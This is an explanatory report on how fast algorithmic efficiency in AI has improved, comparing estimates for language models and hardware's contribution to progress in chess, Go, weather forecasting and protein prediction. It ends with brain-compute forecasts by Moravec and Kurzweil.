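Most of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little text, so its developers could have trained a much smaller model on more text. The balanced model reaches a loss of 2.00 with close to the least compute possible. It needs a third of GPT-3's compute, so the efficiency multiplier is about 3.

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the best-known advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the company. Their 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. Later work traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out some weights, and a training schedule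 that suited some model sizes better than others. The correction is often called Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. It let developers get better results from the same compute by training smaller models on more text, without new chips or a new network design.

The gain from this correction grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. But these figures assume developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and GPT-3 had only about a third of the weights the rule prescribes for its compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate a 2- to 4-fold gain for the largest models of their time, which fits the GPT-3 example.

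### Estimates of the yearly gain

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early estimate in 2020. They re-implemented 15 open-source image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain in efficiency depends on the chosen performance target. The gain looks small if the target is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, and enormous if the target is so hard that early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

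For language models, Ho and colleagues collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They could not retrain them all, so they estimated the gain statistically by adding the publication date *Y* to the scaling law. In their version, the number of weights and the number of tokens each have an effective value that grows over time:

effective *N* = *N* · e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and effective *D* = *D* · e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

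The rates *a* and *b* measure how quickly newer methods come to need less of each input. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If methods used weights twice as efficiently every two years and data twice as efficiently every year, effective compute would double every eight months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compares about 90 versions of its formula. In the preferred version, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.7-fold a year. The paper estimates that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Physical compute therefore accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic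 scale.

No pair of models in their data directly shows a 22,000-fold gain. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, though some are clearly ahead of others. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

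Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They assumed that

capability = *k* · ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is what extra compute adds and *b* is the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much of it.

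Each generation contained only four models, and the estimates of *k* varied between generations. The first two generations give gains of about 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. Across all three, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each score level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median trend across score levels is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and the weighted average is 57-fold.

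The weighted average depends heavily on one score level, where the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. The models at that level appeared within seven months of one another, so the yearly figure extrapolates from a short burst of progress. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic called the method unreliable because its results varied so much between levels, but still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. MIRI's own forecast, which took other evidence into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

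| Estimate | Models from | Measure of performance | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2019 | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6× (1–50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Benchmark average, for models catching up | 16–60× |

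### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI measured how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that already exists. This is easier than reaching a new one, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A developer building the world's most capable model has no better model to distill, so the technique helps much less.

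Progress is harder to measure at the frontier, among the most capable models. The multiplier there is how many times as much compute an old method would have needed to match today's best models. Nobody has trained a 2015 network with 10²⁶ FLOP, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

Benchmarks can also show faster progress than loss. Developers can choose training data that resembles the tests, which raises scores more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this explains much of the apparent gain. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while the later Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

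An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the view that data has mattered more than network design, at least for small models. Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed for the same result 12-fold, and the newest recipe 3.7-fold.

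Together, the newest data and recipe increased effective compute 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so even measured gains cannot always be multiplied together. The yearly gain is well below the other language-model estimates. Patel and Han used only public methods, kept the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and trained models too small to benefit from some of the newer designs.

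Better data may help large models less than small ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits when developers remove poor text. A large model can learn from the poor text too, and strict filtering would leave it with too few tokens. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute.

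Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver, adds more uncertainty. The 2024 study of loss excludes it, and the benchmark studies capture only part of it because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Epoch AI lists estimates of 5- to 30-fold gains for individual post-training improvements. One of these, training models to reason at length before they answer, was worth roughly 10-fold on science and mathematics tests. But reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, which offsets part of the saving in training compute.

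That overview's guess for the total gain, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. A central guess above 3-fold is reasonable because most of the lower estimates for language models leave something out, but the width of the interval matters more than the guess.

### Multiplying the two growth rates

If efficiency grows independently of physical training compute, effective compute grows each year by the product of their yearly growth factors. The table uses Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold yearly growth for physical compute.

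| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Share due to physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3.1 months | 3,400× | 59% |
| 6× | 30× | 2.4 months | 27,000× | 47% |
| 50× | 250× | 1.5 months | 16 million× | 29% |

The highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of about 4,600 after three years. Epoch AI's earlier interval for past growth in physical compute, 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year, gives a factor of only 2.5 over the same period. Better estimates of efficiency would therefore improve forecasts of effective compute more than better hardware forecasts would.

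Efficiency cannot have improved 50-fold a year over the long run. At that rate, it would have improved about ten-billion-fold in the almost six years between the release of the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP to train, so a phone that does a trillion FLOP/s could then train an equally good model in a fraction of a second. Even a 10-fold yearly gain implies a million-fold improvement between the two models, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are.

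MIRI's 16- to 60-fold figure does not belong in this table because it describes how quickly followers reduce the compute needed for an existing capability, while the 5-fold growth describes the largest training runs.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM, an older kind of language model, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back at all the earlier tokens directly.

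They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

- LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 · *C*^−0.067
- modern transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 · *C*^−0.093

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute *C* increases. Setting the two losses equal shows that the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies this ratio by about 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

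Most other improvements made little difference, and their effect did not grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main changes made to transformers since 2017, such as newer ways of marking word order, and the curve kept nearly the same slope. No single change saved more than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains from these changes and the switch from LSTMs gives a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them gained only 7.9-fold.

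In small training runs, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, whereas the 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain. To see whether scale could account for the difference, they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Does it grow with scale? |
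|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6× | Assumed not to |
| Total | About 3,360× | Mostly |

The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 3,360-fold total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, but much closer to it than the small-scale result is.

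The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and this extrapolation extends the curves several orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals as low as 485-fold or as high as almost 36,000-fold. The growth of the transformer's advantage is therefore better established than its size in 2023. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better LSTM settings might also reduce the transformer's advantage.

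The gains from other improvements may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted a constant 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year without improving the method, efficiency appears to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The multiplier over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so efficiency measured that way does not rise. A forecaster who uses the 63% figure would predict further gains from research even if research had stopped.

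Small developers also gain less from the same discoveries. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may bring only a 20-fold efficiency gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. A multiplier taken from the largest training runs would therefore overstate the gain for a university laboratory.

### Whether better methods need more compute

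If part of the efficiency gain comes from larger training runs, a slowdown in hardware would reduce both factors in effective compute. Forethought estimated the size of this effect from an earlier version of the LSTM and transformer results. It found that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

These doubling times correspond to 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold growth a year. While physical compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 16-fold. If physical compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow an estimated 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who treated physical compute and algorithmic efficiency as independent would instead expect 3.3-fold growth. Even 1.9-fold may be too high, because almost all of it comes from the switch to transformers, which developers can make only once.

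Researchers also use compute to find better methods. A method that works well only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so a team with few chips may discard it. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Some kinds of post-training need a capable model to begin with, because developers reward the model for correct solutions and can't do that if it never produces one.

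Finding better data may be less constrained by compute. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train small models on different collections of text and keep the collection that works best. This would still take compute, though less than a frontier training run. The best data set for a small model may also not be the best for a large one. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does.

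The dispute matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. These forecasts often use a number *r*, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Some published estimates of *r* are above 1 and others are below it.

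Many of these estimates assume that efficiency grows only 3-fold a year, and a higher rate would raise *r*. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and removing those gains would lower it. Epoch AI's overview describes such an explosion as less likely than its author previously thought, but does not rule it out.

Forethought adds that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, as they did for transformers, so the number of discoveries available at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of how many are available at 10²⁷. Extrapolating from past progress at constant compute could therefore underestimate future progress as easily as overestimate it. For the near term, the cautious assumption is that efficiency growth slows when compute growth does, though nobody has measured by how much at the frontier.

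### The price of a fixed level of performance

Because developers rarely publish their training compute, some researchers track what users pay instead. They choose a test score and record the lowest price at which any available model reaches it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this price had fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Epoch mainly measured the cost of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with a model that gets at least 81.25% of them right.

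The price of an answer combines several things:

price per answer = operations per answer × cost per operation × markup

Better methods reduce the first term, and better hardware reduces the second. The markup depends on competition. If competition forces a company to cut its price from three times its costs to one and a half times, the price halves without any technical progress.

Hardware explains only a small part of the fall. Dividing the 13-fold fall by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar leaves about 8.7-fold to explain. Hardware may account for some of that too, because recent chips have improved more at generating text than in FLOP/s.

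In *The Price of Progress*, another paper, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They looked only at open models because any company can download and offer them, so competition should keep markups low. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but the two estimates measure different kinds of efficiency.

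The 7-billion-weight model has the same predicted loss as GPT-3 and takes 2.4 times less compute to train, but it does 25 times fewer operations for each token it writes because it has 25 times fewer weights. It takes slightly more compute to train than the balanced model but about half as much to run, so a company with many users would choose it. Prices can therefore fall much faster than training requirements, and a forecaster should not use a price trend as the multiplier in effective compute.

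The price trend also varies with the test and the period. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 per question. About a year and a half later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question, a 750-fold drop, which is far faster than 13-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026.

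Tom's Hardware reports that prices across five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first, but by 32% a quarter two years later. These rates correspond to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year, so extending the 13-fold average would probably overstate the decline over the next few years. Prices also fell more slowly on tests with randomised elements, which developers cannot easily train for. Part of the measured decline therefore probably reflects models tuned to the tests, and prices may have fallen less for users with other kinds of work.

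## Chess, Go, weather and proteins: measuring hardware's share of progress

Chess programs have played against humans since the 1960s, often on machines of known speed, so chess allows a much longer test than language models do of how much hardware contributes to performance. Weather forecasting has a similarly long record, but the records for Go, protein structure and oil exploration are shorter or patchier.

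Chess and Go players have ratings on the Elo scale, which converts a lead of *d* points into the share of points the stronger player should win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating is expected to score 76% of the available points, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%. A chess master is rated about 2,200. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850.

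### How chess programs turn speed into strength

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Each move by either player adds a level to the search. If both players always have 10 moves to choose from, each level multiplies the number of positions by 10. Real programs skip many lines of play that cannot affect their choice. David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that searching one more level requires a machine about six times as fast, as Grace reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013).

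Ken Thompson measured how much each extra level of search raises a chess program's rating. In 1977 he and Joe Condon began building Belle, a chess computer with custom circuits that examined 160,000 positions per second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Belle searched eight levels deep at its first championship in 1978, and in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master (IEEE Spectrum, *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*). Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths, so that only depth could explain the results. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each level added about 200 points. If each level requires six times the speed, that is 77 points per doubling of speed, or 257 per tenfold increase.

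Above 2,000 points, Belle gained less from each extra level. Ernst Heinz later confirmed the decline with 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 searching 5 to 12 levels deep. Levels are also a poor unit for comparing programs from different periods. A programmer in the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* estimates that an extra level adds only about 50 points in newer programs, which search more selectively and often need less than twice the time to go one level deeper.

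### Forecasts of a computer champion

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by two wins to one, with three draws (*Be Afraid*, Washington Examiner, 1997). People had been forecasting such a result for four decades.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | Computer champion within ten years | 29 years too early |
| 1968 | David Levy | No computer would beat him by 1978 | Correct |
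| Early 1980s | Ken Thompson | Title contender at 12 or 13 levels | About 12 levels |
| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil | Computer champion by 1998 or 2000 | 1 to 3 years too late |

Levy, an international master, was betting on his own games. He beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, according to the slides *Chess and Informatics*. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that as late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human.

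Thompson forecast a search depth and gave no date. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, 1,250 times as many as Belle. If each extra level requires six times as many positions, that speed adds four levels to Belle's eight, for a total of 12. If each added level had raised the rating by 200 points, Deep Blue would have played at about 3,100, well above Kasparov. Thompson's estimate of the necessary depth was therefore good partly because he did not assume that each level would keep adding as many points as the early ones had.

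Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later explained that he had also based his forecast on how many moves ahead a champion-level program would have to look. The forecast was close to the actual date in both reported versions. Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes the 1990 book as expecting a computer champion "before the end of the century", while The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gives the date as 1998.

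To turn a required speed into a date, a forecaster also had to predict how fast chess machines would improve. Coding Horror's blog post *Chess* lists the speeds of Deep Blue and its predecessors, which doubled every year, from 50,000 positions per second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997. At the two-year doubling time of transistor counts, the same rise would have taken until 2009. Deep Blue's builders beat that pace with 480 custom chess chips and money from IBM, which took up the challenge only after machines had beaten two grandmasters. The accurate dates therefore depended on IBM's decision to fund the project as well as on the trend in chips.

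### What a regression attributes to computing power

The broadest attempt to measure hardware's contribution comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Neil Thompson, its first author, is an MIT researcher and not the designer of Belle. For each of five tasks, they collected pairs of performance and computing power and fitted a straight line:

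performance = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(computing power)

The slope *b* is the gain from ten times the computing power. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the fitted line accounts for. The last column of the table shows the same fit applied to changes between consecutive data points.

| Task | Data points | Gain per tenfold compute | R² | R² for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
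| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 37% |
| Temperature, 4–7 days ahead | 18–22 | 0.30–0.36 °F less error | 73–92% | 0–8% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement, and that steady gains required exponential growth in it. Weather forecasting needs this growth because a model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as many calculations. The US weather service's average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. By the researchers' fitted line, removing another degree would take about 1,000 times the computing power, or 17 years at the 51% yearly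 growth they found.

In chess and Go, the contrast between linear gains in performance and exponential growth in compute depends partly on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points quadruples the odds of winning. If performance were measured by those odds, it would grow as a power of compute, with no slowdown.

A high R² does not show that hardware caused that share of the progress. Suppose better hardware adds 25 Elo points a year, better software adds another 25, and computing power grows 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. Every data point then lies exactly on a line, so R² is 100%. The slope is 50/0.14 = 357 points per tenfold increase in computing power, twice the true effect of hardware, because it includes the software gains. The real chess data look similar. Programs gained 37.6 points a year while computing power grew 38%, and dividing the two trends gives 269 points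 per tenfold increase, close to the fitted 242. As with Moore's law and Wright's law, when both possible causes grow steadily, the fit can't separate their effects.

Thompson and colleagues defend the causal reading with evidence from outside the regression. Weather services test whether a longer calculation improves the forecast before buying a faster computer, and buyers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines. This shows that computing power helps, but not how much of the progress it accounts for. They also say that their estimate implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use the extra power.

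Comparing changes in performance with changes in computing power removes the trend they share, and most of hardware's apparent explanatory power disappears. The gain per tenfold increase in computing power drops from 242 to 93 points in chess, where it is barely distinguishable from zero, but only from 246 to 209 in Go. This test can understate hardware's role, since programmers may need years to exploit a faster machine and ratings are noisy between programs. Even so, the evidence that hardware contributed to progress is much stronger for three-day temperature forecasts and Go than for chess, despite the 88% figure for chess.

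The protein and oil results are weaker. About 200 papers on protein prediction yielded only five usable figures for computing power, and two of those are for DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, whose methods differed from earlier ones. An appendix reports results for a single program, Rosetta, run with increasing amounts of computing power. On the hardest proteins, its regression table shows a gain of 0.3 points per tenfold increase, compared with 6.7 across different programs. The accompanying text gives the Rosetta gain as 3%, which does not match the table. Most of the 6.7 points therefore probably came from better methods.

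The oil analysis was meant to cover four companies, but only BP's data were usable. The fit attributes a gain of about 10 percentage points a year to computing power and a loss of 14 points a year to easy sites running out. Neither trend can be observed separately, so a small error in the estimate of one would change the estimate of the other.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Chess allows a cleaner test because old and new programs can play each other at any speed. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, took Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, and limited how many positions it could examine. Hippke rated it at each speed from about 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs, then used old benchmarks to match the speeds to machines of past years.

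When slowed to the speed of a 1994 Intel 486 desktop processor, Stockfish played at Kasparov's level. With this software, an ordinary computer could have matched the champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did. Better software was equivalent to at most 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Its advantage shrank on even slower machines, because a good program can still do little with very few calculations.

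The experiment simulated the old machines' speed but not their small memories. It also doesn't show that anyone could have written Stockfish in 1994. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that developers gained some of the knowledge in modern programs by running enormous numbers of games on large computers. Part of the apparent software gain therefore depended on later hardware.

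Christiano also asked for the reverse test, running an old program on a new machine. New programs are adapted to fast machines, so an old program may need far more extra speed to match a new one on new hardware than the new one saves on old hardware. Running both tests would separate general improvements from this adaptation. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure.

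A comparison over eight years worked better. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good desktop processors became eight times as fast over the same period. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so hardware provided about 38% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Hippke's own calculation in Elo points gives 30–50%, a range that reflects two different measurements of the gap between the versions. He tested only fast games of up to 30 seconds.

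Grace reached a similar answer for a much longer period. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades. The evidence on the effect of faster machines is noisy, but it is consistent with hardware providing about half of that improvement. Across the report's six fields, which include factoring large numbers and simulating physics, better algorithms typically brought gains 50–100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware's share was a half to two-thirds. Grace warns that people tend to measure and publicise problems on which progress is fast.

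Another way to correct the chess regression is to use an estimate of speed's effect that does not come from the historical trend. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, speed growth of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year accounts for 28 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or about three-quarters. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Hippke puts the gain at only about 30 points per doubling on fast machines, which would make hardware's contribution 14 points a year, or 37%. A single percentage for hardware's contribution is misleading even for chess, because the share depends on the period and on how fast the machines already were.

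### Go and the missed forecast

Go was much harder to search than chess. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. Programmers also lacked a good way to score an unfinished Go game, whereas in chess even counting the pieces helps.

From 2006, Go programs improved by playing many quick, partly random games from each position to the end and choosing the moves that won most often. Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is one unit of the head start that a weaker player receives. Progress was uneven from year to year. In one series of challenge matches, the head start the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then stayed the same over another three years.

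In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take about ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

Coulom's guess was reasonable given the existing trend. When DeepMind published its results, a single-machine version of AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs, which suggests a lead of roughly 1,000 Elo points. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, gaining that lead would take about 12,000 times as much. Computing power used for Go had been doubling every year, so that increase would have taken 13 or 14 years.

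AlphaGo changed the method by using two neural networks. One proposed promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others, and the second estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself. Running AlphaGo on more than 20 times as many processors helped much less than the new method did. The larger version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of about 210 Elo points.

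But hardware also made the new method possible. Even the single machine had eight GPUs, and training the networks took many more calculations. A commenter on Christiano's post credits most of the improvement to hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods were fairly old. The commenter also reports that KataGo, a later Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search, a level older programs could not reach even on large clusters.

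Processor speed during a game doesn't capture this change, because much of the computing happens before the game starts. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, played on four of Google's AI chips, a smaller machine than the one used by the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and won 100–0 against that version. A forecaster tracking only the hardware used in matches would have expected AlphaGo Zero to be the weaker player.

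### When hardware predicts performance

Hardware trends predicted performance best when the method stayed much the same, one score measured success, and the record covered decades. Three-day temperature forecasts met all three conditions from 1972 to 2017. Weather services solved the same kind of physical equations on ever finer grids and compared the results with measured temperatures. But satellites and other instruments also improved during this period, so not all of the gain in accuracy came from computers.

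Chess met the conditions well enough for Thompson and Kurzweil, who also knew in advance from the world champion's rating what level a program had to reach. To make their forecasts, they then needed only the programs' current rating, the rating gain from extra speed and the growth of speed.

In Go, the score and the target were just as clear, but the method changed, and weather forecasting has since changed in a similar way. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90% of the measures tested. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. Extending the earlier trend in forecast error against supercomputer power would not have predicted these results.

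## Forecasts that compare computers with the brain

General intelligence has no rating scale like the one in chess, so some forecasters have used the human brain as the target. They estimate how much computing the brain does, project when a machine at a given price will match it, and take that year as the likely date for human-level AI. They could be right about when the hardware will arrive but wrong about what it will be able to do, or the reverse.

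### Moravec: scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. Such a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million of these detections ten times a second:

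100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which led him to a figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

Moravec estimated the brain's memory by assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That comes to 100 terabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio he had found in computers built since the 1940s. A machine with this ratio can run through its whole memory in about one second.

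The step from retina to brain is the weakest part. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his 1988 book *Mind Children* scaled by the number of neurons rather than by volume and arrived at 10¹³. He switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. But with the neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain), scaling by number gives only 10¹², a hundred times less than scaling by volume.

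Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which had roughly matched Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

He expected machines with this power to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. Supercomputers would reach that power sooner, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do. He also argued that AI had improved as fast as researchers got better computers. For example, programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces at 100 MIPS.

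In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depended on the power of the median researcher's computer. If it did, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up progress.

### Kurzweil and the hardware record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10¹⁶ and cut his estimate of the brain's memory a hundredfold. He expected human-level AI in 2029, about a decade after sufficiently powerful hardware, because he thought the software would take longer.

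| Forecast | Brain's speed per second | Brain's memory | Price and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | – | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 100 terabytes | $1,000 in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 125 terabytes | $1,000 by about 2020 for speed, 2023 for memory |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 terabytes | $1,000 by about 2020 for speed, 2018 for memory |

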